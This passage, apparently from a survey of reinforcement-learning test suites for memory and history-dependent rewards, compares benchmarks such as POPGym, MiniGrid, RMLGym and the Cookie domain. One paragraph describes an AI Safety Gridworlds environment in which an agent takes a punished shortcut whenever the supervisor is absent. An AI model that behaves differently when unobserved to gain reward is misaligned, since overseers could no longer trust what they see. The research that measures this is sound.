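seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$. For the final success rate, about ten seeds were enough to detect a gap of 10 points, so a gap of 5 points would need about 40. Many researchers instead report whether each run "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed some threshold. That verdict would need about a hundred seeds for the same 10-point gap, because 76% of its variation came from chance in the evaluation episodes. The figures will differ in other domains, but they are a reason for caution about small differences between averages of five runs.

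Network size and training settings can matter as much as memory. In several simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only part of the state did better than memoryless agents that saw all of it. Memory of the hidden part can't explain this, since the memoryless agents could already see it. In one maze, collecting experience from 256 copies of the environment at a time instead of 64 generally improved performance, even though the total amount of experience was the same.

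### What other test suites isolate

Some suites focus on memory. POPGym, published by Morad and colleagues in 2023, is a varied collection of partially observed tasks for comparing types of memory. As Reveron-Fonseca notes, memoryless policies were competitive on several of them, so a low score on those tasks does not always indicate poor memory. In MiniGrid's memory task, the agent sees an object, walks down a hallway and must choose the matching object at the end. This isolates recall well but requires the agent to remember only one fact.

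*Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) uses tests that require more memory. In its version of a robot-arm task, the target moves every 50 steps, and the robot sees the new position for only the first two steps. It must remember this position until the target moves again. It must also remember its joints' positions from one step to the next to work out how fast they are moving.

Other tests start from a formal description of the task. RMLGym lets a designer specify a task in a language for monitoring programs and turns the monitor's verdicts into rewards. Because the designer supplies the rule, such a test measures how well an agent learns to follow a history-dependent reward, not whether it can discover one. Rewards are hard to compare when each agent receives a different kind, so Adalat and Belardinelli measure task completion separately. By that measure, agents rewarded for how fully they satisfied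 the specification did at least as well as agents given true-or-false rewards, and sometimes better.

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, published by Leike and colleagues in 2017, tests whether the reward an agent sees leads to the outcome its designers want. Each environment gives the agent a reward and also keeps a performance score that the agent doesn't receive. In one environment, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut, but is present in only some episodes. The performance score penalizes the shortcut in every episode. An agent that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away therefore earns more reward but a worse performance score than an agent that never takes it.

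| Test | Reward depends on earlier events | Hidden state | Rules change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie, Symbol, 2-Keys | Only because state is hidden | Yes | No |
| OfficeWorld | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues' large grid | Yes | Yes | No, but earlier events open or block cells |
| MiniGrid memory task | Only because state is hidden | Yes | No |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Mostly no | Mostly no | In some environments |
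| NS-Gym | No | Mainly the change itself | Yes |

None of these tests combines a history-dependent reward and hidden state with rules that change by themselves. A small grid in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* comes fairly close. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes and earns a reward for avoiding an enemy. Whenever the agent meets the enemy, the two lanes swap their probabilities of containing it. The agent's own history determines every swap, so a finite automaton can predict the probabilities exactly, even though the rules seem to change to an agent without memory.

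The Cookie domain could easily become a combined test. Suppose the chance that the cookie lands in the green room rose from 1/2 to 9/10 halfway through training. The four-state machine would still record the right facts, but the best search order would change. An agent would need 2.1 visits per cookie if it looked in the green room first, and 2.9 if it kept looking in the blue room first. Such a test could distinguish an agent that remembers the wrong events from one that remembers the right events but has outdated probabilities.

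### Does anyone score the learned reward itself?

Most of these tests score only the policy, which can hide mistakes in the reward or the memory. In the simplified Cookie domain, for example, the three learned automata had 91, 116 and 220 states but all led to the same reward.

A few of the experiments in earlier sections evaluate the learned model directly. Wu and colleagues reported the size of each machine, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their learned machine with a perfect one written by hand, and Early and colleagues checked the predicted reward at each step.

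A direct test would run the learned machine on new histories, including some that the trained policy seldom produces, and compare its rewards with the true ones. This test would have caught the mistake in the recharging machine that Topper and colleagues inferred. But it would not be enough by itself, because the one-state cookie machine would pass despite being useless as memory.
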